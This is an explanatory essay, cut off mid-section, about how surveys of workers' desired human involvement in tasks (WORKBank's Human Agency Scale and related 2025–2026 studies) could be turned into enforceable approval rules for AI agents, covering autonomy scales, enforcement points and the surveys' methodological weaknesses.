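# Using surveys of how much human involvement each task needs to set limits on AI agents

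## What would it mean to turn a survey answer into a rule for an AI agent?

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to plan and carry out work in several steps, with other programs as tools. A chatbot can answer a question about a spreadsheet, but an agent can open the spreadsheet, correct it, save it and email it to a client. Each of those operations is a tool call, in which the model produces a request in a set format and the software around the model carries it out. People who want to limit agents pay so much attention to tool calls because that software can refuse a request, such as one to delete a file, even though the model's reasoning is hard to inspect.

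An agent's deployer, the organisation that puts it to work, has to decide how much the agent may do before a person steps in. Governments have begun to push for such limits. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, described a framework under which organisations limit their agents' autonomy and access to tools, and define the significant checkpoints where a person must give approval. Someone still has to work out which moments in each job are significant.

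One option is to ask the people who do the work how much human involvement each task needs. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers this question, using a five-level Human Agency Scale that runs from H1 (the agent does the task alone) to H5 (the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement). The workers' answers are elicited requirements. A specification is a requirement precise enough that one can check whether a system meets it, and turning the answers into specifications takes more steps than it might seem.

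### Tasks and tool calls

The list of tasks comes from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's public database of occupations, which describes more than 900 occupations through short task statements. According to O\*NET's *Task Statements*, release 31.0 contains 18,838 of them, each tied to exactly one occupation. A task counts as core if it scores at least 67% on relevance and averages at least 3.0 on importance; the others are supplemental. The department gathers the data through continuing surveys of workers, with occupation experts filling in for some jobs. O\*NET also groups the tasks into broader activities, ranging from more than 2,000 detailed work activities to 41 very general ones.

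The first task on O\*NET's *Credit Analysts* page, for example, is to analyse credit data and financial statements to judge how risky a loan would be. An agent doing that job might fetch bank statements, query a credit bureau, calculate some ratios, draft a memo, enter a risk grade in the loan system and email the applicant. O\*NET covers all of this in one sentence. The agent's log could have fifty entries, few of them specific to credit analysis, since agents send email in almost any office job. The survey answer is about the task, but the limit has to apply to individual tool calls, and nothing in O\*NET connects the two.

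### Four meanings of "required involvement"

Suppose the credit-risk task scores 3 out of 5 for human involvement in a survey. That score could mean any of four things.

The survey answer could reflect how much involvement analysts want. They may enjoy the work, fear for their jobs, or dislike signing a memo they didn't write. It could also reflect how much involvement the task needs for good results, if an analyst and an agent together grade loans better than either does alone. A bank could test that by counting the loans that go bad under each arrangement.

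The 3 could also reflect the limits of current technology. Perhaps agents misread scanned statements and somebody has to correct them. A better model could make that answer obsolete within months. In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) propose a way to measure this kind of need, called assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of benchmark tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, a standby user starts approving and rejecting its actions. In later rounds the user gives more help, starting with advice, until the agent passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its autonomy level.

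Lastly, the 3 could stand for what safety or the law requires. A lender may need somebody who can explain a refusal and reverse it, however good the agent is. That person provides human oversight, which is the ability to understand, approve, stop or correct what a system does. Oversight is narrower than involvement. An analyst who writes half the memo is involved, but may have no power to stop the agent from sending it.

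| What the answer expresses | Who is well placed to give it | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| What workers want | The workers | Job security, pay, experience with agents |
| What good results need | Whoever can compare outcomes | Evidence on quality |
| What current technology needs | People who test agents | A new model or tool |
| What safety or law demands | Regulators, courts, risk managers | New rules, or a change in what is at stake |

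What a worker wants, what improves the result, what an agent can do alone and what the employer requires can all differ for the same task. An analyst who is sick of reading financial statements would hand the task to an agent. The bank's loan data might show that the analyst's local knowledge improves the grades. The agent might be able to finish without help, but the bank's lawyers might still insist on a person's signature. If a survey doesn't specify which of the four it is asking about, its answers will be a mixture that no later step can separate.

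Engineers ran into a version of this confusion well before language models. In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) distinguish two meanings of "autonomy". Self-sufficiency is what a machine can do unaided, and self-directedness is how free it is from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more alone than NASA allowed, but a large team of engineers micromanaged them from Earth because a mistake would have been so expensive. Bradshaw and colleagues call this under-reliance, and they call the opposite error, giving a machine more freedom than it is competent to handle, over-trust.

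Feng and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI agents. They argue that developers can decide how much an agent does without its user separately from how capable it is. An agent whose only tool is a calculator can run all day in the background without supervision, while a far more powerful one can stop and consult its user before every action. Their assisted evaluation fits awkwardly with this distinction because it measures how much help an agent needs to succeed, which depends largely on capability. An agent that can pass alone may still have been designed to ask. The distinction still holds, and it matters for surveys because an expert's opinion that an agent could do a task alone is not by itself a reason to let it.

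### From an answer to a rule in five steps

The proposal is to ask people, combine their answers, translate the result into rules, enforce the rules and check the outcome. Information can be lost at each step, and the final rule may be enforceable yet have little to do with what anyone answered.

**Ask.** The respondent and the person who later uses the answer must have in mind the same task and the same one of the four senses. An analyst picturing a small car loan will answer "Should a person be involved in assessing credit risk?" differently from one picturing a loan for a factory.

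Setting one rule for a task means combining different people's ratings, and an average can hide their disagreement. If five of ten analysts rate a task 1 and the other five rate it 5, the average is 3, a level none of them chose. Whoever combines the ratings has to record how much the analysts disagreed and who disagreed, because a split between novices and veterans calls for a different rule from a split between people who handle different kinds of loan.

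A rule based on a survey answer has to preserve both the answer's scope (which tool calls it was about) and the kind of involvement people had in mind. Software that controls agents typically uses permission rules that let a tool call run, send it to a person or block it. "Equal partnership", the middle of the Human Agency Scale, has no obvious counterpart among those three. Few people would call it a partnership if a system interrupted an analyst for approval forty times an hour, even though that involves the analyst a great deal.

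The rule has to hold even when the agent's model would act against it. An instruction to check with the analyst works only if the model follows it. An enforcement point, a software component outside the model that can stop a tool call before it runs, works whether or not the model follows the instruction. It can guarantee that an email isn't sent until someone clicks to approve it, but not that the person has read the email.

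The reason for asking must be kept to the end, because it determines how to check the rule. If the rule was meant to improve loan decisions, the check is whether they improved. If it was made because analysts wanted to stay involved in the work, someone should go back and ask them. If it was meant for safety, an auditor could plant a few bad memos and see whether the approvers catch them, since a log of approvals wouldn't show whether their oversight is effective. The Singapore framework includes regular audits of whether human oversight stays effective over time, according to Rahmat Lim's *Singapore launches new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, a law firm's summary.

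### Three tests for a usable requirement

A requirement derived from a survey answer should pass three tests: two people read it the same way, software or an auditor can detect a breach, and someone has the authority to impose it.

"Moderate collaboration needed" is too vague to work as a rule. One engineer would build a daily summary for the analyst, another would build a shared drafting screen, and both could defend their choice. A more specific rule would be "the agent may not send a credit decision to an applicant until a credit analyst has approved that decision." Two engineers could still argue over what counts as approval, but they would build roughly the same thing.

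The second wording also makes violations easier to detect. Software can hold the message until someone approves it, and an auditor can search the records for decisions sent without prior approval, which isn't possible for a failure to "remain meaningfully engaged". A rule is also easier to enforce when it names the actions it covers. Feng and colleagues list as an open problem that an agent told to seek approval before consequential actions may not reliably identify which actions are consequential.

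A rule also needs authority, which is what surveys are least able to supply. A researcher with 1,500 responses has no power over a bank's software. The bank does, and a regulator or a customer with a strong contract might. Feng and colleagues suggest another route, an "autonomy certificate". A developer would submit its agent to an outside body, with evidence that the agent stays at or below a given level of autonomy. The body would run its own private tests and then certify that level as the maximum. A new tool or working environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would have to renew it. The scheme is more complete on detection than on authority, since the certifier could be a government agency, a non-profit or a company, and a non-profit's certificate binds nobody until someone with power refuses to deal with uncertified agents.

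Levels also tend to leave out who is responsible for the result. EE World's *researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* reports on a paper in which David Kaber, of North Carolina State University, reviews criticisms of such scales, including that levels of automation "do not identify responsibility for system outcomes". A rule such as "an analyst must approve" specifies what the programmer should build, but not who is responsible if the analyst approves a bad loan.

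A statement can pass one of these tests and fail another. A worker who says "I want to approve every email to my clients" has given a clear and checkable requirement, but the employer is free to ignore it. Management may fully support a company policy that "humans remain in control" even though the policy is too vague for an auditor to identify a breach.

### Where the scales came from

The practice of describing human involvement as a ladder goes back to underwater robots. In the 1970s divers were reaching the limits of safe depth, and engineers wanted machines that a person could operate from the surface. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how an operator might control such machines at different degrees of automation. At MIT's Man-Machine Systems Lab, an operator could record a routine for taking a nut off a bolt, have a mechanical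 arm run it, and take back control by pulling on the stick or pressing stop. Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels of automation. At the lowest level, the person does all the work. At successively higher levels, the computer offers options, acts once the person approves, or acts unless the person objects in time. At the highest level, it decides and acts without consulting anyone.

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens refined the idea by splitting work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage could have its own level. A bank might let an agent gather statements and calculate ratios unaided but leave the decision to a person. Setting a level for each stage is much closer to a permission rule than giving the whole task a single number. Sheridan remarked the same year that people had taken the published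 levels more seriously than expected.

In 2012 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the Department of Defense drop the debate over levels of autonomy. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, the board reasoned that no single level describes a whole mission, because a mission consists of many functions that change and overlap, each with its own division of work between person and computer. Bradshaw and colleagues add that it is not always clear which of two actions is "higher" on the scale, and that levels give designers too little guidance. *To automate or not to automate advocating the cliff edge principle* similarly criticizes older taxonomies for describing automation without explaining how or why to give a particular task to a person or a machine. These objections apply most strongly to a level set for a whole job or mission. For one narrow action,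 such as sending a credit decision, "a person approves first" is fairly clear guidance.

Narrowing doesn't resolve the objection that the parts of a job depend on each other. Levels encourage the idea that a machine can take over some of the work and leave the rest unchanged. Researchers call this the substitution myth, and Woods, one of Bradshaw's co-authors, had been criticizing it since at least 2002. When a machine does part of a job, the person's part changes too, often into setting goals and monitoring, and they may no longer have enough context to decide well. For example, an analyst who only approves finished grades misses things about a borrower that they would have learned by reading every statement. So a worker who says in a survey that a task needs a little human checking is probably thinking of the checking they could do now, while they still do the rest of the work, but the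 rule would apply after they had stopped doing it.

The Human Agency Scale defines its levels by the person's part in the work rather than the machine's, and Shao and colleagues stress that a higher level is not better. It still assigns each task one level on a single ordered scale.

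## What have the surveys asked, and what did they find?

The Human Agency Scale comes from the first large survey to ask about human involvement task by task. Shao and colleagues collected the answers in a database called WORKBank, which holds ratings of 844 tasks by both workers and AI experts. Later researchers have reused the survey's questions almost word for word, so its design choices also affect their results.

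### Choosing the tasks and the workers

Shao and colleagues started from 18,796 O\*NET task statements in 923 occupations. To find the tasks a software agent could plausibly do, they asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o whether each occupation mainly involves using computers and whether a person could finish each task on a computer. They also dropped tasks that workers rarely do and tasks missing O\*NET's core or supplemental label. That left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations.

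A one-line prompt to a language model is a crude filter. Ranjit, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?*, applied the same two tests and noticed that GPT-4o sometimes excluded nursing and teaching jobs, which AI plainly affects. They manually exempted 427 occupations from the tests. This matters for setting limits from WORKBank because tasks removed at this stage have no rating.

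Between January and May 2025, Shao and colleagues recruited 1,678 workers. Of these, 1,060 came through Prolific (a platform that pays people to take part in studies), 184 through the freelancing site Upwork, and 434 through LinkedIn and flyers. The Prolific recruits had to have a job and use a computer or mobile device for at least a quarter of their work. Shao and colleagues then kept only occupations with at least ten respondents, leaving 1,500 workers in 104 occupations, dozens of which had only ten or eleven respondents. The mix of sectors roughly matches that of the American workforce, though the respondents are younger. The recruits gave 7,016 task ratings before the cut, so tasks in WORKBank average at most about eight ratings each.

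### The interview and the two questions

Each session began with a short spoken interview. Workers described their job, their usual tasks, the software they use, the three tasks that take up most of their time, and how they imagined using AI. They could correct the transcript as they went. Describing their own working day first was meant to help them rate tasks from experience rather than from a general feeling about AI. They then rated tasks from their own occupation, skipping any they had never done.

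For each task, workers first rated how worried they would be about losing their job if AI could do it, and how much they enjoyed doing it. To measure automation desire, the survey then asked them to imagine an AI system that "can do this task for you completely" and answer "how much do you want it to do it for you?" on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely).

Workers then rated how far the task involves physical action, uncertainty or high-stakes decisions, specialist knowledge, and dealing with other people. After these ratings, they answered the question that gives a level on the Human Agency Scale. This time the AI system would only assist, and the question was "how much collaboration between you and the AI system would be needed" for the work to be effective. The five answers correspond to the scale's five levels.

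| Level | Definition | Answer the worker chose |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The agent handles the task entirely on its own | No collaboration needed |
| H2 | The agent needs minimal human input to perform at its best | Limited collaboration |
| H3 | Agent and human are equal partners and do better together than either alone | Moderate collaboration |
| H4 | The agent needs human input to complete the task successfully | Considerable collaboration |
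| H5 | The agent cannot function without continuous human involvement | Essential collaboration |

The first question is about what the worker wants and the second is about what the task needs, but Shao and colleagues report the answers to both as what workers desire.

Workers who answered 3 or higher on collaboration also ticked reasons from a list, which included that the task involves high-stakes decisions "which I would like to control" and that it needs validation or oversight to ensure quality. Those reasons could be more useful than the number to someone writing a permission rule. A worker who wants to control a decision needs the agent to stop before making it, while a worker worried about quality might be content to check a sample afterwards.

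The 52 AI experts rated the same tasks on the same two scales, but for them one scale measured how far current AI could automate the task, and the other measured what level of human involvement was feasible. Each task received ratings from at least two experts. Shao and colleagues recruited the experts by word of mouth. Twenty-five were PhD students, fifteen worked in industry, and the rest were professors and postdocs.

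### What workers wanted to hand over

For 46.1% of the tasks, workers' average desire for automation was above 3, which Shao and colleagues count as a positive attitude. Almost nine tasks in ten averaged between 2 and 4, with only 7.1% at 4 or higher and 6.2% at 2 or lower. When workers gave a rating of 3 or higher, the reason they ticked most often was freeing up time for higher-value work, in 69% of cases. They ticked repetitiveness and better quality in 47% of cases each.

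Sectors differed a great deal. In arts, design and media, only 17.1% of tasks had an average rating in support of automation. One art director was happy for AI to make the workflow less tedious but wanted "no content creation". Across all tasks, workers were somewhat less keen to automate work they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) or work they thought they might lose their job without (−0.22).

Similar tasks can rank very differently depending on the job. Scheduling appointments with clients, a task for tax preparers, ranks first with a perfect 5.00. Contacting customers about changed travel arrangements or to confirm reservations, a task for ticket agents and travel clerks, ranks near the bottom at 1.67. An agent would do both by sending a customer a message about a time and a place. A permission rule for the message-sending tool could not fit both scores unless it also took into account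 which job the agent was doing.

Shao and colleagues also compared the ratings with data on how people were using Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, around the end of 2024. The ten occupations with the highest average desire for automation accounted for 1.26% of use. This is a fair reason to ask people instead of relying on usage logs, since early chatbot users are an unusual group. It also means many of the workers who most wanted automation came from occupations with little experience of it.

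### How much collaboration they chose

On the collaboration question, H3 was the level workers chose most often in 47 of the 104 occupations. "Editors" was the only occupation in which workers mostly chose H5, though editors' opinions varied in the interviews. One was resistant to AI and would check each of its suggestions "very carefully", while another, with more than ten years' experience, hoped to use it more in proofreading within a couple of months.

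The experts mostly chose H1 for 16 occupations, including computer programmers and travel agents, and H5 for only two, mathematicians and aerospace engineers. They were judging the systems of early 2025. Workers generally chose higher levels than the experts.

Workers' spoken answers are often closer to a requirement than their scores are. About 23% of workers imagined AI in a particular role, such as a tool that checks quality-control reports and flags suspect samples. Another 23% described a general assistant, and 16.5% mentioned handing over some part of their work completely. One worker who pictured a research assistant added, "I review every answer because we cannot rely on its accuracy." Unlike a score of 3 or 4, this answer specifies what the person does, how often and why, and it implies that the review could stop once the AI is reliably accurate.

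### Green lights and red lights

To turn the ratings into advice, Shao and colleagues plotted workers' desire for automation against the experts' view of what AI could do, dividing the tasks into four zones.

| Zone | Workers' desire | Current capability | Share of the 844 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation "Green Light" | High | High | 43.1% |
| Automation "Red Light" | Low | High | 31.6% |
| R&D Opportunity | High | Low | 12.7% |
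| Low Priority | Low | Low | 12.6% |

The zones don't take the collaboration question into account, though a manager in a hurry could easily read their names as permissions. A task can be in the Green Light zone even if most workers said that doing it well takes considerable collaboration. A task can also be labeled "high" desire without a positive average rating. The two high-desire zones together hold 55.8% of the tasks, but only 46.1% of all tasks had a positive average, so about eighty of the tasks in those zones had an average of 3 or lower.

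Shao and colleagues used the zones mainly to criticize where investment goes. They had a language model match companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator to the tasks their products serve. Of the matches, 41.0% fell in the Red Light and Low Priority zones, which they call a critical mismatch. But those zones contain 44.2% of the tasks, so the matches were spread about as one would expect if the founders had paid no attention to workers' wishes, rather than gone against them.

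### Two papers on meaningful work, one sample

Researchers at Nokia Bell Labs and several universities have studied whether how meaningful workers find a task affects how much of it they would hand over to AI. They published two papers in 2026 that use the same group of workers. Both papers describe 202 workers, with an average age of 42.6 and 61.9% of them women, rating 171 tasks from 22 occupations. The papers' findings on workers therefore count as one survey.

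The researchers recruited workers through Prolific and kept only tasks that at least three of them knew very well. WORKBank required only that a worker had done the task before. Each worker rated about three tasks on average, for 620 ratings in all.

Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, based a measure of pointlessness on the anthropologist David Graeber's theory of "bullshit jobs", which even the people doing them consider worthless. Workers rated five statements about each task: that it feels pointless, that nothing important would change if they stopped, that it doesn't contribute to their organisation's goals, that they would be embarrassed to explain it to an outsider, and that they do it only for bureaucracy or appearances. The five ratings were correlated closely enough that the researchers combined them into a single score. Scores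 can differ widely within one job. One nurse, for example, found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful but saw less meaning in recording patients' information and vital signs.

Workers then answered WORKBank's two questions. For each standard deviation increase in how pointless they found a task, their desire for automation was 0.39 points higher on the five-point scale, and the collaboration they thought it needed was 0.22 points lower. Both confidence intervals are well clear of zero, but the second effect is small. Even a difference of two standard deviations corresponds to less than half a level on the Human Agency Scale, so how pointless workers find a task only weakly predicts the level they will choose.

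The tasks that scored high on pointlessness include processing loan applications and drafting or reviewing legal documents, which should worry anyone planning to base limits on these answers. A bank that loosened supervision of the tasks its staff found pointless could loosen it where a wrong decision can seriously harm a customer. Ghia and colleagues say that a task can feel meaningless and still serve compliance or accountability, and they offer their score as one consideration among several. They also note that they measured whether workers think AI could do the task, not whether it can.

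In the other paper, by Ranjit and colleagues, the workers rated each task on 33 statements about meaning, status and well-being, and on twelve traits they might want in an AI system. A separate group of 197 AI developers rated the same traits, and their preferences often differed from the workers'. Both groups also answered the collaboration question. Ranjit and colleagues then had GPT-4o play workers and developers to rate 10,131 tasks in 512 occupations.

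Their main finding is that AI may be affecting the parts of work that people like. They used a patent-based index to estimate which tasks AI could affect. The more exposed tasks scored higher on creativity, happiness and freedom, while the less exposed ones scored higher on relationships and in-person contact. When they repeated the analysis with only the human ratings, six of the seven differences pointed the same way. The exception was creativity, so that result depends on the simulated workers.

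Simulated ratings have a more basic drawback for setting limits. A deployer has some reason to respect the requirements workers give because those workers do the job, but it could not tell its staff that limits based on simulated ratings came from people like them. GPT-4o's ratings are still useful for spotting patterns across thousands of tasks, because on average they were about as close to the human workers' ratings as the workers' were to one another.

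### Delegation in everyday life and work

The most recent of these surveys goes beyond paid work. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 289 American adults conducted between April and July 2026. The researchers wrote 45 short scenarios in nine areas of life, such as booking travel, managing medication, screening job applicants and cancelling subscriptions. Each person rated one randomly chosen scenario from every area, which gave 2,601 ratings, so the researchers could compare how the same person feels about different kinds of task.

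Their main question again supposed an AI system that could do the whole task, and asked "how much of the task would you want it to do?" Answers ran from none of it to all of it:

| Answer | Share of ratings |
|---|---|
| None | 16.0% |
| A little | 17.7% |
| A moderate amount | 25.6% |
| A lot | 25.8% |
| The entire amount | 15.0% |

Travel (2.40) and communication (2.37) had the highest averages on a scale from 0 to 4, and mental health (1.51) had the lowest. The workplace scenarios averaged 1.96, and the respondent wanted AI to do everything in only 11.1% of them.

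Wheeler and colleagues then tested what predicts these answers, using a regression that accounts for each person having answered nine times. Trust in the AI agent was by far the strongest predictor among the attitudes they measured. Each extra point of trust, on a five-point scale, was associated with 0.47 points more automation. The model predicts answers nearly a full step apart for two otherwise similar people considering the same scenario if one trusts the agent "a little" and the other "a lot". In a second analysis, which treated the answers as ranked categories, each point of trust tripled the odds of choosing a higher category (odds ratio 3.03, 95% CI 2.52 to 3.65).

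Other factors had smaller effects. Wanting the AI to take the lead added 0.20 per point, and having already used AI for the task added 0.16. Expected savings raised the answer slightly, and worry about a less fulfilling life lowered it slightly. Privacy concerns had no measurable effect when the model included the other factors.

Respondents rated how much they trusted an agent with the particular task, so a low rating may partly reflect a delicate task. Their general attitude to AI predicted almost nothing in the full model, which fits that reading. But trust also depends on the agent, and people's experience of agents changes. If a respondent's trust rises after a few good months with a new model, their answer may well rise too, even though the task and the harm a mistake could do are the same. A survey at a single point in time cannot separate the effects of the task and the agent, or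 show that trust causes the preference.

Wheeler and colleagues also asked how much collaboration each task would need, in nearly the same words as WORKBank. The answers did not predict how much of the task people wanted to hand over (odds ratio 1.00). Someone can want AI to do almost all of a task and still think the task needs a lot of their involvement. This is a problem for any scheme that treats a strong wish for automation as permission to leave people out.

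Respondents who wanted at least some automation also described in their own words how the AI should work. In about a quarter of the usable answers, they asked it both to carry out the task and to help or work alongside them. Wheeler and colleagues call the pattern they see in these answers "bounded autonomy", in which the agent does much of the work and the person keeps the decisions that matter. One respondent came close to writing a permission rule, asking for an agent that would find and coordinate appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

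However, only 8.8% explicitly kept a right to review, choose, override or give final approval. The rest may have taken that right for granted or never thought about it, and the question did not require them to address it. The sample also leaned towards people comfortable with AI: everyone had used it, 62% felt positive about it, and more than half used language models at least daily. Scenarios averaged fewer than 60 ratings each, which Wheeler and colleagues considered too few for comparing individual tasks, and WORKBank has far fewer per task.

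### What the answers were for

Shao and colleagues wanted to influence what researchers and companies build. They advise developers to build fully autonomous agents for H1 tasks, and agents that can coordinate and communicate with a person for H3 tasks. This advice suits a product team, which can treat an average as a rough indication of demand and change the product when customers complain. It is less useful to a deployer setting an agent's permissions, because the WORKBank questionnaire had no question about which steps of a task a person should approve.

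Most later uses have stayed close to the original purpose. According to Shao and colleagues, WORKBank is the basis for JobBench, a test of AI agents released in May 2026 and built around work that professionals want to delegate. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) uses WORKBank's ratings as a stand-in for workers' welfare to weight the items in an AI benchmark. *Auditing Student-AI Collaboration* (2026) adapts the Human Agency Scale to twelve study tasks, such as debugging code and formatting citations, and compares how much control students want with how they use AI. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) uses the scale's five levels to classify 250,000 conversations with AI by how much control the person kept. This classification describes what people did, which may differ from what they would have chosen or what was wise.

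Two of the proposals come closer to setting limits. Wheeler and colleagues suggest that general-purpose agents should let users choose their own approval checkpoints, and should take more or less of the lead at different stages of a task. Ghia and colleagues suggest using workers' expectations to detect problems. If people keep overriding an agent on a task that was expected to need little involvement, the deployer should reconfigure the agent. Neither team has tested its idea on a working system.

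*From Tool to Agent* (2026) observes that preference studies mainly examine what workers want AI to do. It studies people whose employers have already installed AI systems, and who must work within whatever lines of authority and accountability came with them.

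## Do the answers measure what a task requires?

A deployer that takes a task's level from WORKBank treats that level as a property of the task, like a bridge's load limit, which an engineer can test. But the level for "analyse credit data" comes from a few people answering one question. Whether it describes the task itself depends on how they understood the question, what they knew, what they had to lose, and whether another small group would have answered differently.

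### Needed or wanted

In their collaboration question, Shao and colleagues ask workers what a task needs, but they report the answers as what workers desire. The two can differ. For example, a translator who thinks AI drafts need heavy correction, but hates correcting them, would truthfully answer "considerable collaboration", or H4. Anyone reading that answer as a desire would wrongly conclude that the translator wants to be closely involved.

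The same ambiguity affects the gap between workers and experts. Shao and colleagues say that workers prefer more human agency than experts consider technologically necessary. But if the workers answered the question as worded, they were estimating what the task requires, just as the experts were, and running agents on the tasks could show which group was right. If the workers answered with what they wanted, such a test couldn't resolve the difference. The scores alone don't show how the workers interpreted the question.

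The same confusion appears where others reused the question. Ranjit and colleagues describe it as a measure of desired collaboration, but their prompts for GPT-4o label it the "Required Human Agency Scale". One of the prompts for simulated developers mixes desire and requirement in a single item. It asks how much collaboration between user and AI the task would need, but the answers range from not wanting the AI to do the task at all to wanting it to do the whole task. A developer who thinks a task needs constant collaboration would pick "Entirely" based on the wording of the question, but something near "Not at all" based on the descriptions of the answers.

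The five levels also use different criteria. H2 is about the agent's best performance, H3 about whether a person and an agent together do better than either alone, and H4 about whether the agent can finish the task successfully without human input. A task can fit two levels at once. If an agent can't negotiate a contract without a lawyer, and the lawyer negotiates better with the agent than without it, H3 and H4 both apply, so two lawyers who agree on every fact could choose different levels.

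None of the definitions mentions harm. An agent that sends 999 of every 1,000 payments correctly needs hardly any human input to perform well, which suggests H1 or H2. But the one incorrect payment might do enough harm to justify requiring approval for all of them.

The experts' ratings have a similar gap. The experts judged feasibility, so their ratings resemble the "AI exposure" scores that economists use to estimate how far AI could affect each job. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025) criticises those scores for measuring whether automation is feasible while ignoring the economic, legal, ethical and social factors that determine whether it happens.

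### What workers had just been asked

Shao and colleagues asked respondents about job worries and enjoyment just before asking how much they wanted a task automated, and about stakes, expertise and empathy just before asking how much human involvement it needed. The earlier questions could influence the answers to these two main ones. The researchers chose this order deliberately and call it guided consideration. There is a good argument for it, since someone asked without these prompts might forget that a task involves calming an angry customer.

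An earlier survey question can change the answer to a later one. For *Priming and Communication* (1988), Fritz Strack, Leonard Martin and Norbert Schwarz asked students how happy they were with life and how often they went on dates. The two answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first (a correlation of −0.12), but the correlation was 0.66 when the dating question came first. Later studies mostly found much weaker effects. Ulrich Schimmack and Shigehiro Oishi pooled them in 2005 and concluded that question order usually matters little for life satisfaction, because people draw on the same few important facts whatever they have just been asked. Order might matter more in surveys about AI agents, because people may have less settled views on working with agents than on their own lives, but that is a guess.

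Any effect in WORKBank could change the scores themselves. A worker who has just been thinking about high stakes and hard-won expertise will probably say that more collaboration is needed, and one who has just been thinking about losing their job may want less automation.

Question order could also create or inflate correlations. In the workers' ratings, interpersonal communication most clearly distinguished H5 tasks, and the question about it came immediately before the one about human involvement. The finding may still be real, since communication stood out in the experts' ratings too. The same doubt applies to the modest correlations between desire for automation and job worry or enjoyment.

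Nobody seems to have tested whether question order affects answers on the Human Agency Scale. Shao and colleagues' robustness checks cover agreement among experts and the influence of workers' backgrounds and attitudes, but not a different question order. Ranjit and colleagues put the collaboration question near the end for everyone, but workers answered 45 other items first and developers only 12. The 33 extra items were about meaning, status and well-being, so any difference between the two groups' answers could come partly from workers having just thought about those topics.

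The researchers could answer the question with little extra effort by running a split-ballot experiment. They would randomly give half the workers the collaboration question first and the other half the current order. They could also vary the wording, asking some workers how much collaboration the task needs and others how much they would want. If all four groups gave similar answers, most of the objections so far would be much weaker.

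### Fear, inexperience and hypothetical answers

In the spoken interviews, 28.0% of WORKBank's workers voiced fears or other negative feelings when asked how they imagined using AI. Of these, 45.0% distrusted its accuracy or ability and 23.0% feared that it would replace them. Only about 6% of all the workers therefore raised the fear of replacement unprompted, although others may have kept it to themselves. The workers had also just explained, step by step, how they did their main tasks, and somebody worried about automation might understandably hold back.

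Shao and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may not have answered honestly because they worried about job security or surveillance. They reply that resistance is itself valuable input, which should guide how companies deploy AI. That seems right for their purpose, since a developer needs to know that people will resist a product, whatever the reason. But knowing that workers resist doesn't help someone writing a specification, who has to distinguish tasks that require a person from tasks that workers are afraid to lose.

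Workers would have more incentive to misreport if their answers had consequences. A worker on Prolific could answer freely because nothing at work depended on it. If a bank ran the same survey to set its agents' permissions, an analyst could protect a job by exaggerating how much human involvement a task needs. Another might understate it to look modern in front of a manager. Even if WORKBank's answers are completely honest, the same questionnaire might not get honest answers when it is used to set the rules.

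Workers can also answer sincerely and still be wrong. Shao and colleagues say that workers may not have been fully aware of what AI can and can't do, and that they partly mitigated this by keeping only occupations with at least ten respondents. More respondents reduce random error, but they don't correct a misconception that the respondents share. The average answer is still a guess if nobody in the occupation has watched an agent do the work.

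Experience can also make people less willing to delegate. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey let people choose whether their pay would depend on an algorithm's forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the algorithm make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. If people were surveyed again after a year of working with agents, they could therefore ask for more human involvement or less.

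What people say they would do also differs from what they do. Economists call this hypothetical bias and have studied it mostly with money. James Murphy and colleagues compared 28 such studies in *A Meta-analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (2005). The median ratio of stated to actual payments was 1.35, meaning that people said they would pay about a third more than they did when the money was real. That figure can't be applied to handing work to an agent, where even the direction of the bias is unclear.

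*Human-AI Collaboration at Scale*, from a group that includes two of WORKBank's creators, has the largest set of behavioural data rated on the same scale. The data are conversations with the Claude.ai chatbot from April and May 2026. A language model classified 72% of them as H4, where the person leads and the AI assists, and only 18.2% as H1 or H2. WORKBank's workers, by contrast, leaned towards H3.

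The share of conversations in which the AI worked largely alone (H1 or H2) varied a great deal with the kind of task:

| Task category | Share at H1 or H2 |
|---|---|
| Creating presentations | 58.7% |
| Converting documents | 53.3% |
| Creating spreadsheets | 42.9% |
| Personal medical guidance | 4.9% |
| Troubleshooting consumer hardware | 4.2% |

So the kind of task clearly matters to how people use AI, but nearly every category contained conversations across the whole scale. The researchers conclude that the task alone doesn't determine how much control people keep.

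The difference between H3 and H4 may come from the product studied and a change in definition, so it doesn't prove that people behave differently from how they answer surveys. The conversations came from a consumer chatbot, and the sample left out Anthropic's agent products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork. A chatbot waits for the next message, which makes it hard for the person not to lead. The two studies also define H4 differently. In WORKBank, it means that the agent can't complete the task successfully without human input, which is a claim about the agent, while in the chat study it means that the person is in charge.

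The classifier is another weak point. For each measure, the researchers compared the model's labels with their own on ten conversations from a public dataset. Agreement was 56% at first, and they revised the instructions until it reached 100% on the sampled data. They then checked on 10,000 conversations that the model wasn't giving them all the same label, but this doesn't show that the labels were right. A better comparison would record people's preferences and observe the same people, as *Auditing Student-AI Collaboration* sets out to do with students.

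### How much of an answer belongs to the task

Even if all workers understood the question and answered honestly, they would still rate the same task differently. A level can describe the task only if differences between tasks are detectable despite this disagreement between workers.

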